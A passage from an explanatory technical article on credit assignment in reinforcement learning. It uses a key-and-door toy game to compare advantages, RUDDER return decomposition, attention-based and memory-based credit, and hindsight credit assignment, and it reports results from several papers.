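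Luck in this sense covers more than chance. Space Invaders in MinAtar has no random transitions, yet the luck term raised the average score from 15,116 to 18,087 with eight-step updates. Pan and Schölkopf think this is because the agent can't see the full state of the game, so some events look random to it. In the later paper's test on BattleZone, a tank game with a limited view, an agent with a long memory became much less uncertain about what it would see next than an agent that saw only the last four frames. So the agent with the long memory can predict some of what counts as luck for the other. If a warehouse robot drops a crate because of a loose gripper that its sensors can't detect, the drop will also count as bad luck.

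### Credits that change with the policy

Because the advantage compares an action with the policy's average behaviour, the same earned win gets different credits when the agent's habits change.

| Policy | Starting value | Take the key | Glance left | Open door A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses everything at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Takes the key half the time, always opens door A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
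| Always takes the key and opens door A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three rows, the agent takes the same actions, the environment responds the same way, and the single-swap drops are still 0.5, 0 and 1. The rows differ in how surprising each action is. An agent that has mastered the game gets no credit for any of its actions, because the critic already predicted that it would win.

This holds for every deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. The value of the state is then the value of that action, so the action's advantage is zero, even if the action is a mistake. Suppose an agent always takes the key and then always opens door B. It loses every time, and the starting value, the advantages of its actions and the luck are all zero. An engineer looking for negative advantages among those actions would find none, although the agent gives up a certain win in every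 episode. State importance would still be 1 at the door, because its formula includes the action the agent never takes.

One remedy is to compare the chosen action only with the other actions. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024) do this for deterministic policies, without a critic, in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*. Their score is the probability of reaching a chosen outcome after the agent's action, minus the average probability after the alternatives, with the agent following its policy from then on. For the agent that always takes the key and opens door A, the scores are 0.5 for the key, 0 for the glance and 1 for the door. These scores match the single-swap answer exactly, while the advantages are all zero.

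The method needs the environment's transition probabilities, and exact calculation is impractical for long episodes. Saulières and colleagues therefore work backwards through short stretches. They find the most important action in the last few steps, describe the state before it as a subgoal, and look for the action that did most to reach that subgoal. In one game of Connect Four, a move three turns before the end scored 0.726 for winning, and the two moves after it scored 0.099 and 0.16. Further back, the subgoals became so specific that hardly any action made them likely, and many scores were close to zero.

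### Errors in the critic

The values so far have been exact, but a real critic may be out of date. Suppose an engineer examines the earned win with a critic from early in training, when the agent still acted at random. The agent now always opens door A but still takes the key only half the time. The old critic gives 0.5 to the door and nothing to the key, while a current critic would give 0.25 to the key and nothing to the door. An engineer relying on the old critic would therefore blame or praise the wrong step. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that a value network's output doesn't respond to a change of policy until someone retrains the network. They also cite Schaul and colleagues, who found that the gaps between action values in Atari games changed drastically during training while the agents' average returns stayed the same. A summary based on those gaps could therefore highlight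 different moments from one week of training to the next, even if the agent played no better or worse.

Rarely visited states cause another kind of error. A critic learns from what the agent does, but judging a choice also requires the value of the alternatives. An agent that leaves the key in one episode out of a thousand will have played without it only about ten times after 10,000 episodes, and an average of ten coin flips is typically off by about 0.16. If the agent always opens door A, the true gap between taking and leaving the key is 0.5, but the estimate could easily be 0.35 or 0.65. State importance is especially prone to this error because it uses the value of the worst action, which a trained agent has usually learned to avoid. If the agent never leaves the key, the training data can't correct the estimate.

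Such errors can show what the agent has learned. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), some participants saw an agent's action values broken down by type of reward. The breakdown showed that the agent predicted penalties for attacking friendly units. The paper calls this paranoia and describes it as a possible bug in the value estimates. These estimates could help explain why the agent chose as it did, but they would be misleading as an account of what its choices caused.

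### Comparing gaps with actual losses

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such gaps predict how much wrong actions reduce an agent's return. They defined the true criticality of a moment as the drop in expected return if the agent acts at random for the next n steps and then goes back to its policy. They estimated it by rerunning the game many times from the same point, for n from 1 to 32, and compared the result with a measure that needs no reruns. For agents trained with the APE-X algorithm, this measure was the gap between the highest and lowest action values. For agents trained with A3C, it was the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities of the actions.

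The relationship between the gaps and true criticality was weak and noisy. In the shooting game Beamrider, many moments with the largest gaps had a true criticality of about zero when the A3C agent took up to four random actions. In Pong, the A3C agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, but its network still seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations, so near-perfect play does not guarantee reliable gaps.

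Grushin and colleagues converted the gaps into safety margins. A safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take in a row before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit, with about 95 percent confidence. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, 47 percent of losses occurred at moments with the lowest 5 percent of safety margins, so a human supervisor who watched only those moments could see almost half of the losses. This result depends on the policy's action probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about critics. It also doesn't show that the agent's action caused the loss, because a margin can be small when the agent acts correctly in a dangerous position. Testing for causation would require returning to that moment and changing the agent's action.

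## Return decomposition: RUDDER and other models that predict the return

Return decomposition starts from finished episodes, whereas a critic values one state at a time. It trains a model to predict the final return from the whole sequence of states and actions, then divides that prediction among the steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind, whose name stands for "return decomposition for delayed rewards".

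"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" illustrates the idea with someone who repairs pocket watches and sells them. The sale price is known and the repair costs arrive immediately, but the delivery costs arrive later and depend partly on the brand. If the repairer knew the average delivery cost for a brand, they could count it at the moment of repair. They could then decide whether the brand is worth repairing by averaging these immediate costs. RUDDER similarly moves a late reward to the steps that made it likely, so that the expected future reward after each step is zero.

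### From a prediction to a new reward

The method assumes that episodes end, that there is no discounting, and that the whole reward comes at the end. It has four steps:

1. The agent plays, and a buffer keeps the episodes whose returns were unusual or hard to predict.
2. An LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, learns from these episodes to predict the final return at every step.
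3. The algorithm subtracts each prediction from the next one and pays out the difference as the new reward for that step.
4. After the last step, it pays a correction equal to the actual return minus the final prediction.

If gₜ is the prediction after step t, g₀ is zero and T is the last step, then

credit at step t = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

correction = G − g_T

These rewards always add up to G, the original return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this reward redistribution. Because every episode keeps its total, every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policies stay the same. This result, their first theorem, holds however badly the network places the rewards.

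The second theorem concerns good placement. A redistribution is optimal, in their sense, if the expected sum of the new rewards still to come is zero after every step. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected credit for a step is the difference between two consecutive action values:

credit at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Both values are defined for the original task and one policy. When the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the credit is the change in the probability of success.

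According to the third theorem, an action's average new reward under an optimal redistribution is its original action value minus an amount that depends only on the state. The advantages therefore stay the same, so the algorithm can estimate which action is better by averaging immediate rewards, without waiting for the episode to end.

The choice of an LSTM matters because a network that predicts the return afresh from each state makes a slightly different error each time, and every change in the error produces a spurious reward. An LSTM's consecutive predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to cancel. The LSTM also tends to change that memory only when a step provides strong evidence about the return.

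Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that they first tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function and failed. In one of their artificial tasks, RUDDER had already found the right behaviour while the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as values. The return is less uncertain near the end of an episode, so the late predictions improved first, and learning to make them led the network to store the decisive early event. Credit can therefore be good enough to learn from while many of the predictions used to compute it are still wrong.

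### The two wins with a perfect predictor

Suppose the network predicts the expected return exactly, for the agent that chooses everything at random.

| Episode | First action | Glance | Door A | Correction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned win | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lucky win | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the earned win, taking the key receives a credit of 0.5, which matches its single-swap drop only by coincidence. This 0.5 is the policy's average return, and the first action receives it because the predictions start from zero. Leaving the key receives the same 0.5 in the lucky win. Without this starting amount, the credits equal the advantages, which are 0, 0 and 0.5 in the earned win and 0 at every step in the lucky win.

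In the lucky win, the correction term correctly captures the effect of the coin flip. But it also includes the network's errors, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede that one can't tell the two apart early in training. In some experiments they spread the correction evenly over all the steps. The three steps of the lucky win would then receive credit of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, so the useless glance would get credit for part of the coin flip's effect.

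RUDDER handles one kind of failure well. If the agent takes the key and opens door B, the credits are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the negative credit identifies the mistake. Arjona-Medina and colleagues see this as a benefit when learning from human players, because the penalty goes to the move that spoiled the episode and the good moves keep their reward.

Chance events in the middle of an episode are harder to handle. The difference between two action values has two parts:

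Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = Adv(sₜ, aₜ) + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The bracketed term is what Pan and Schölkopf define as the luck in the move to the current state. RUDDER adds it to the credit of the next action. Suppose that, when the agent has no key, a lamp lights just before the door step if the coin flip was favorable. If the lamp lights, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 1 at the door step, and RUDDER gives choosing door A a credit of 0.5, although choosing door B would also have won.

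This doesn't mislead the learning algorithm. Door B would receive the same bonus whenever the lamp is lit, so the bonus cancels when the algorithm compares the doors. But a person reading the record of one episode sees only the 0.5 next to door A. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a prediction difference as an information gain, meaning how much a step helps predict the final reward, and a lamp can help a lot without causing anything.

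The credits also depend on the agent's policy. If the agent takes the key half the time and always opens door A, the steps of the earned win get credits of 1, 0 and 0, because the win is certain once the agent has the key. Leaving the key gets 0.5, so the difference in credit between taking and leaving it now matches the key's single-swap drop. But opening the door gets no credit, even though its drop is still 1.

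### Contributions and slopes

Sensitivity analysis is another way to divide a prediction among its inputs. It measures how much the prediction would change if an input changed slightly, which is the slope, or gradient, of the prediction. Earlier researchers had used these gradients to train policies, a technique called backpropagation through a model. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list several technical drawbacks, such as instability and vanishing or exploding gradients, but their main objection is that a gradient doesn't measure how much an action contributed.

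For example, a network that predicts probabilities usually squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, and the output is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. If the network gives an episode a probability of winning close to 1, all the slopes are therefore close to zero, even the slope for the decisive action.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead use contribution analysis, which divides up the prediction itself. The first of the three versions they consider is the difference between consecutive predictions. The second, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a reference input to the actual input. It averages the prediction's slope with respect to each part of the input, then multiplies that average by how far that part moved. The contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the two inputs.

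The choice of reference strongly affects how much credit each step gets. Let k be 1 if the agent takes the key and 0 if not, and let d be 1 for door A and 0 for door B. The expected result is then 0.5 + k(d − 0.5). If the network computes exactly this formula, integrated gradients divide the earned win as follows.

| Reference episode | Credit for the key | Credit for door A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the key, open door B | 0 | 0.5 |
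| Leave the key, open door A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take the key, open door B | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows each change only one action, so they reproduce the single-swap drops for the key and the door. No single row contains both drops. Someone has to choose what to compare the episode with, and the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

The third version, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and works backwards. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same in every layer. Where a unit multiplies two inputs, the proportions are less obvious, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues list three possible rules, one of which splits the relevance equally. The result also depends on the network's internal structure, so two networks that make identical predictions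 can assign different relevance to the same step. This is a serious problem if the relevance is supposed to describe the environment.

RUDDER normally uses prediction differences. The other two methods use later parts of the episode to credit an earlier step, which makes the new rewards noisier and is a good reason to avoid these methods in training. But an explanation of a finished episode should use that later information, since the key mattered in the earned win only because the agent later opened door A. A prediction difference can't include this, because the network makes its prediction about the key before the agent has chosen a door.

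The paper also describes input zeroing, which sets one input to zero and records how much the prediction changes. This resembles a single swap inside the network. Like the but-for test, it misses an input if another one would have been enough for the same prediction, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and relevance propagation detect such redundant inputs.

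### Explaining away

In a Markov decision process, a late state has to record any earlier progress that still matters. At the doors, for example, the state includes a flag for whether the agent holds the key. A network that receives this flag can predict the result from the last step alone, so it doesn't need to store information about when the agent took the key. The later state then receives the credit for what the earlier action caused. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

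The earlier agent, which picks up the key half the time and always opens door A, wins 75 percent of its episodes. A network that doesn't use the key until the last step predicts 0.75 after both the first action and the glance. When the agent has picked up the key, the network then uses the flag to predict 1. It assigns rewards of 0.75, 0 and 0.25 to the three steps, while a perfect predictor would assign 1, 0 and 0. Leaving the key also gets 0.75 at the first step, so the key appears to make no difference, even though the network's final prediction is correct in every episode.

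The remedy is to give the network only the changes between consecutive steps. The key flag changes once, when the agent takes the key, so its difference is zero at every later step. To predict the final result, the network has to store the event when it happens, and its prediction can change at that point.

This works if the differences are statistically independent, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues state as an assumption. The assumption holds in the key-and-door game as long as the agent acts at random. But if the agent opens door A whenever it has the key and door B whenever it doesn't, the choice of door reveals whether it took the key, and the network can again delay its prediction until the last step. The assumption is least plausible for trained agents, whose behaviour people most want explained, because they usually adapt their later actions to their earlier ones.

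For Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network both the change between frames and the current frame, so its input again included any progress visible on the screen. They added training terms that encourage early predictions and held back the accumulated reward until the end, so the network had to keep track of it. They also reduced the influence of the new rewards when the network's final predictions were poor. That check can't detect explaining away, because a network can predict the final return perfectly and still credit the wrong step. They blamed explaining away for RUDDER's failure in the basketball game Double Dunk, where the final score was −5.1 with RUDDER and −0.3 without RUDDER.

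Ferret's doctoral thesis on credit assignment and interpretability, *On Actions that Matter* (2022), describes three kinds of remedy: removing information from the observations, compressing them, or limiting how much a model may learn about the future. Each deliberately makes prediction harder so that the model has to use information from earlier steps.

### Tests on delayed rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks and measured how many episodes it took to reach 90 percent of the best expected return.

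- In Grid World, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. The agent can run away at once and collect small rewards as it goes. It does better on average if it first goes to the bomb to defuse it, which succeeds half the time and brings a reward of 1,000.
- In The Choice, the agent picks the left or right half of a tree and then moves through it at random. Each point it visits adds to a reward that arrives at the end, so the effect of the first choice lies beneath a lot of unrelated variation.
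- In Trace-Back, only the first two moves of an episode matter. The right pair brings −50 at once and 150 at the end, while any other pair brings 50.

RUDDER learned faster than every other method in all three tasks. In Trace-Back with a delay of 20 steps, two versions of RUDDER needed about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes on average. The fastest of the reward-shaping methods, which add rewards but keep the original ones, needed about 36,000. Q(λ), which learns action values with eligibility traces, needed about 187,000.

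These results are evidence about causes as well as speed. In Trace-Back, the first two moves determine the whole return, and an agent could hardly learn this so quickly from credit that consistently favoured the later moves. But learning time is an indirect test of the credit, which may have contained a lot of error that averaged out over a thousand episodes.

The larger experiment compared agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for improving policies, with agents trained with both PPO and RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Agents with RUDDER learned faster in 32 games, and those with PPO alone learned faster in the other 20. Final scores were higher with RUDDER in 29 games and lower in 23. The gains were clearest in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because their rewards come late.

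| Game | Final score, PPO | Final score, PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the new rewards went to surfacing for oxygen, which the game doesn't reward immediately. In Hero, spurious new rewards helped lower the final score from 32,383 to 15,068. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most of the failures to the LSTM.

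To save computing time, they divided the games into stretches of 512 steps and treated each stretch as a new episode. A reward in one stretch could affect the credit given in an earlier stretch only through the critic's estimate of future reward. An explanation of a long game based on this version could therefore never directly credit a decision for a reward several stretches later, however much the decision contributed to it.

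The paper's best-known picture shows a turn in Bowling. The game gives reward only after the turn is over, but RUDDER moves it to the frames where the player steers the ball towards the pins and where the pins fall. In a similar picture for Venture, credit rises as the player approaches a treasure. Arjona-Medina and colleagues present these pictures as visual confirmation that RUDDER detects relevant events. Steering is a plausible cause, but people judge it plausible because they already know how bowling works. The picture doesn't show what would have happened had the player steered differently. The frames where the pins fall also get credit, and they make a high score more predictable, but by then the player can no longer affect the result.

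### Attention and memory as credit

SECRET (Ferret et al., 2020) assigns credit using a network's attention weights. A Transformer, the type of network used in most language models, processes the steps of an episode in order and predicts whether each reward is positive, negative or zero. For each prediction, it gives the current step and every earlier one an attention weight, which determines how much information it takes from that step. The weights add up to 1, and SECRET treats them as shares of the reward.

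SECRET hides part of the state to make the network attend to earlier steps. In grid worlds, for instance, the network receives only the area around the agent. As Ferret explains, the network should then attend to the steps that reduce its uncertainty about the reward. SECRET averages the resulting credits over many stored episodes and turns them into extra rewards that leave the best policies unchanged. It is mainly meant to transfer knowledge from one environment to another.

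In the key-and-door game, a SECRET network whose input doesn't include the key flag has to attend to the first step to determine whether the agent took the key. It needs this information in both episodes to distinguish a certain win from an even chance of winning. SECRET redistributes only the rewards that the network predicted correctly, so if the network happened to predict the lucky win, leaving the key could get a large share of the credit. The attention would accurately show which step the network used, but not that leaving the key helped.

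Ferret's thesis argues that credit assignment and explainability share partial solutions, because both estimate how important an action is. An agent may make thousands of decisions, and Ferret suggests that a person start with the ones that received the most credit, which is a reasonable way to decide what to inspect first. But the thesis also sets a stricter standard. It defines the most influential actions as those without which the outcome would not have happened, which is close to the but-for test, and it calls for a causally correct reference method to compare practical methods with. It rates RUDDER and SECRET as meeting four of six criteria for good credit, assuming that their networks estimate exactly the quantities they should.

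Ferret gives the same rating to three other methods, including Temporal Value Transport (Hung et al., 2019) and Synthetic Returns (Raposo et al., 2021). Temporal Value Transport uses an agent with an external memory. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier step, the algorithm adds the value of the present state to the learning target for that step, however long ago it was. If an agent at the door recalls taking the key, the algorithm would raise the value of taking it. The memory weights show what the agent recalled, which may help explain why it chose door A, but an agent can also recall things that had no effect on the result.

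Synthetic Returns fits each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier steps:

predicted reward = b(sₜ₊₁) + g(sₜ₊₁) × Σ c(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here b is the part of the reward that the new state predicts by itself, g controls how much the past counts in that state, and c is the credit of each earlier step. The algorithm adds c to the agent's ordinary reward. Explaining away can occur here too, since b may account for the whole reward if the new state records what the agent did before. Because c depends only on the state and the action, taking the key gets the same credit whether the agent then opens door A and wins or opens door B and loses. This credit may describe the general effect of taking the key, but it can't separate the causes of the two results.

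### Step rewards that add up to the return

Other methods learn a reward for every combination of state and action and require only that these rewards add up to the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several. The simplest divides the return equally among the steps, so each action in either of the two wins would get a third. Randomized return decomposition fits the return using a random selection of steps from each episode, which makes long episodes easier to handle but loses some accuracy.

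The method that Lin and colleagues propose, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point and trains a network so that

R(first part) + R(second part) ≈ return

They argue that dividing a return between two parts is easier than dividing it among many steps, and each possible cut gives the network another example to learn from. A step's reward is R for the episode up to and including that step, minus R for the episode up to the step before. A second network then averages this difference over the different histories that lead to the same state. If the fit is good, the resulting action values differ from the original ones only by an amount that depends on the state, so they lead to nearly the same policy.

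For explanation, the trouble is that many different sets of rewards fit equally well. The key-and-door game allows all three of these.

| Step | Rewards A | Rewards B | Rewards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the key | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Glance with the key | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Glance without the key | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Open door A with the key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Open door B with the key | −1 | −1 | 0 |
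| Open either door without the key | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each column adds up to the correct expected return for every possible sequence of actions. Each also satisfies the condition set by Lin and colleagues wherever one cuts the episode, and ranks the available actions correctly in every state once later rewards are included. An agent could learn from any of them. Yet all the credit for the earned win goes to the key, the glance or the door, depending on the column.

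The data don't determine which column is right, so the one the network learns depends on its design, initial weights and training. RUDDER avoids this ambiguity by requiring every prediction to match the expected return at that point in the episode. For a given policy, only one set of predictions does this perfectly. The first credit still includes the average return, and each later action's credit still includes the luck of the transition before it.

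### Bookmarking the decisions that change the state

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tests which parts of the state the agent's actions control, without using a return predictor. The algorithm counts how often each part changes after each of two possible actions. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it labels that part "controlled". It labels a part "clock" if it nearly always changes, "static" if it never changes, and "noise" if it changes equally often after either action. It then bookmarks the situations in which a controlled part can change and records the average return after each action there.

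The main experiment uses a version of RUDDER's watch-repair example. The agent sees a watch from one of four brands and decides in the first step whether to repair it. Its later actions don't matter. Fifty steps later, a repaired watch brings in its sale price minus transport costs. Repairing is worthwhile for two of the brands.

In all 20 runs, the algorithm correctly identified that the actions controlled only whether the watch was repaired. It reached 95 percent correct decisions after 1,532 episodes on average, while Selvakumar's own implementation of RUDDER took 3,327. Nineteen of the 20 bookmarking runs reached that level between episodes 1,196 and 1,221, and the other took 7,757. The task suits the method very well, since it has two actions, five clearly separated state variables and one decision that matters. RUDDER's slower learning here doesn't show how the two methods would compare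 on Atari games, where the state is a screen of pixels.

The label "controlled" is a claim about the environment that Selvakumar could check against the rules of the task, so it is closer to a causal explanation than an attention weight or a change in an LSTM's prediction. But an action can control something that doesn't affect the reward. If pressing a button turned on a decorative light, the light would count as controlled. The algorithm has to use average returns to estimate whether a controlled change affects the reward, and these are still averages over episodes. If an agent opens doors at random, the algorithm would bookmark the decision about the key and find an average return of 0.5 whether the agent takes the key or leaves it.

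In a second experiment, the agent was a language model that completed tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. Text has no fixed set of variables to test, so Selvakumar replaced the test with a rule that bookmarks every tool call that changes an app's state. In most episodes, the bookmarks whose output was most similar to the final observation, measured by shared words, got the most weight. The success rate was 45.8 percent, compared with 35.4 percent when every step had equal credit, but each figure comes from a single training run. On the easiest tasks, the success rate was lower than with equal credit, at 50 percent compared with 58.3 percent. A high weight in this version means that a call's output shared many words with the final observation, whether or not the call helped to complete the task.

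## Hindsight credit assignment: how the outcome changes the odds of an action

Return decomposition works forwards through an episode and records how each step changes a prediction of the result. Hindsight credit assignment starts from the result and compares the probability the policy gave an action at the time with the probability that the agent took that action, given what happened later. An agent that picks doors at random opens door A half the time when it has the key. In the episodes it wins with the key, it always opens door A. Knowing that the agent won therefore doubles the probability that it opened door A, so that action gets credit for the win. An action whose probability stays the same gets no credit.

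Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced the method so that an algorithm could learn which actions were relevant instead of relying on elapsed time. They also wanted it to learn from each episode about actions the agent hadn't taken, which ordinary learning from returns can't do.

### From Bayes' rule to credit

Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. This is the hindsight distribution. By Bayes' rule,

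h(a | s, y) = P(y | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(y | s)

Dividing both sides by the policy's probability gives the identity behind the whole family of methods:

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The left side is how much knowing the later state changes the probability of the action. The right side is how much the action changed the probability of the later state. A ratio above 1 means the action made the state more likely, a ratio below 1 means it made the state less likely, and a ratio of 1 means it didn't change the state's probability. Calculating the right side directly requires a model of the environment, while the left side only requires guessing which action the agent took, usually from a short list.

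The state-conditioned version multiplies each later reward by this ratio:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ × h(a | s, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | s) × rₜ₊ₖ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the average covers all episodes that continue from s, whatever action the agent took first, so a single episode can update every action. In the earned win, suppose the final state shows only that the agent won. The ratio is then 2 for door A and 0 for door B. Subtracting 1 gives the weights for the advantage. The win therefore counts +1 for door A and −1 for door B, even though the agent never opened door B. Schubert thinks such updates could lead to methods that learn from less data.

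Hindsight credit assignment fits awkwardly with explanation. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches a rewarding state by a long detour when another action would have led there directly. They argue that the direct action should get more of the credit, because an agent that reached the state is more likely to have taken it. This is a sensible lesson for the next episode. But on Halpern's definition, an actual cause must have happened, so the direct action can't have caused this reward because the agent didn't take it.

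The return-conditioned version uses the return G in place of a later state:

credit = [1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)] × G

The term in brackets is the coefficient, and by the same identity it equals 1 − P(G | s) / P(G | s, a). It is 0 if the return was as likely after the action as it was on average under the policy, and negative if the action made the return less likely. The policy's average includes the action itself, so the coefficient can't exceed 1 − π(a | s). It reaches that maximum when the return was impossible after any other action. Under a condition discussed below, the average credit over episodes in which the agent took the action equals the action's advantage.

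### The earned win in hindsight

For the agent that chooses everything at random, the two wins give these coefficients.

| Action | Policy probability | Probability given the win | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned win: take the key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Earned win: glance left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Earned win: open door A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lucky win: leave the key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lucky win: glance left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
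| Lucky win: open door A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The return is 1, so these are also the credits. Door A correctly gets no credit in the lucky win, and the credits match the advantages in both episodes. That match partly depends on the numbers in the game. When a win pays 1 and a loss 0, the credit after a win is the advantage divided by the action's chance of winning. An action that raised the chance of winning from 1 percent to 2 percent would also get a credit of 0.5 after a win, although its advantage is only 0.01.

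Harutyunyan and colleagues say that the coefficient expresses an action's impact on the return if everything else stays unchanged, including future decisions and the randomness of the environment. Taking the key is a counterexample. Its coefficient is 0, but if the agent had left the key and everything else had stayed the same, including the choice of door A, the agent's chance of winning would have fallen from 1 to 0.5.

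The coefficient is 0 because the hindsight distribution pools all the wins regardless of the later decision, and half of them began with the key. Among wins through door A, two thirds began with the key, so the coefficient becomes 1 − 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.25. The agent's experience therefore contains the information needed to credit the key, but conditioning on the return alone discards it.

The method also fails to penalize mistakes that lead to a loss. If the agent takes the key and opens door B, the return is 0, and multiplying by it makes every credit 0, even though opening door B has an advantage of −0.5.

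Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, trace this to the original proof's condition that every return possible from a state must remain possible after each action. Here, a return of 1 is impossible after door B. They show the effect with two slot-machine arms. One pays 1 and the policy picks it two thirds of the time, while the other pays −2. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3, even with a perfect hindsight distribution.

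In such cases, even the sign of the credit can depend on the choice of reward scale. If the key-and-door game gave a reward of −1 for a win and −2 for a loss, door A's credit in the earned win would be −0.5, even though door A would still be the better door and the win would have the same causes.

### Learning to guess the action

The algorithm learns the hindsight distribution by training a network as a classifier. After each episode, it pairs every state with each state that followed it and trains the network to predict from each pair the action the agent took in the first state. The network doesn't need the number of steps between the two states as an input. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the results also hold for a version that depends only on whether the agent reached the later state at some point, with less weight on later arrivals. The return-conditioned version pairs each state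 with the return, sorted into a few bins, instead of with a later state.

They tested both versions on three small tasks, averaged over 100 runs each, against a standard method that estimates advantages from returns.

The first task, Shortcut, is a chain of states. In each state, the agent can jump to the goal or move one state along. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 1. In a chain of five states, the state-conditioned version was faster at learning to take the shortcut. Harutyunyan and colleagues also compared its estimates with the exact advantage of the shortcut, so this is the only task that tested the credit itself. When the agent rarely took the shortcut, 1,000 episodes gave the standard method few examples to learn from, and the hindsight estimates were more accurate.

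In the Delayed Effect task, the first action determines whether the last state brings a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same either way. When the researchers added random rewards along the chain, the state-conditioned version performed best. The return-conditioned version did no better than the standard method, because it had to learn the pattern of the noise before it could infer anything from a return.

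In the third task, Ambiguous Bandit, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state. The rewards in the two states overlap heavily, with means of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Both hindsight versions learned faster than the standard method. When the agent couldn't see which state it had reached, only the return-conditioned version still learned faster.

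In Delayed Effect, the state-conditioned version did well even when it stopped three steps after the first action and relied on a critic for the rest. The state at that point contains no information about the first action, so a perfect classifier would have added nothing. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that the classifier changed faster than the policy, which made the credits inaccurate in a way that happened to push the policy in the right direction and speed up learning.

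### Larger tasks

The three tasks are tiny, and Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger ones to future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) tested the state-conditioned version with neural networks on Atari games, where a direct implementation barely learned. Until the classifier has learned something, the credits are useless or wrong, so the policy can't improve faster than the classifier does. Negative rewards caused a worse failure. If the classifier doesn't yet use the later state, a positive return pulls the policy towards the classifier's predictions, while a negative return pushes all the probability onto the action to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. In Pong, the policy collapsed into always taking the same action.

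Alipov and colleagues made two main changes. They built the policy's own probabilities into the classifier, so it only has to learn how the later state changes them. They also weighted temporal-difference errors instead of raw rewards, which keeps negative totals from persisting. Their algorithm did better than the standard actor-critic method in many games where credit assignment is hard and the classifier could make accurate predictions, such as the shooting game BeamRider.

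With the first change, the classifier's probabilities initially match the policy's, so every ratio starts at 1. A ratio of 1 may therefore mean either that an action was irrelevant or that the classifier hasn't learned about it yet.

*Hindsight-DICE* studies the return-conditioned version, which divides an action's probability under the policy by a learned hindsight probability and subtracts this ratio from 1 to get the coefficient. If the policy's probability and the correct hindsight probability are both 0.5, but the classifier estimates the latter at 0.01, the coefficient is −49 instead of 0. Adding these coefficients to PPO made learning erratic. Capping the ratio at 1 helped somewhat, but it also rules out negative coefficients, so no action can count as having made the outcome less likely.

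*Hindsight-DICE* addresses this with an existing technique for comparing the behaviour of two policies. One network learns a ratio by solving an optimization problem whose solution is bounded, and a second predicts how likely each return is. Multiplying their outputs gives the hindsight ratio without a direct division. In a grid task where the agent collects diamonds and avoids fire but receives the total reward only at the end, the method quickly reached the maximum reward, while plain PPO settled on a worse policy. The method also learned faster and reached a higher final reward than the other methods across three benchmark tasks.

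### Counterfactual Credit Assignment: hindsight without the action

Hindsight can also improve the baseline that an algorithm subtracts from the return. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Alice, who plays soccer with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Before the game, Alice could only guess that her team had an even chance of winning. An algorithm that uses this guess as its baseline reinforces everything she did. If the baseline also accounts for what the game revealed about Megan, the win is expected, and Alice's actions get almost no credit.

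The credit for an action is then

credit = G − V(s, Φ)

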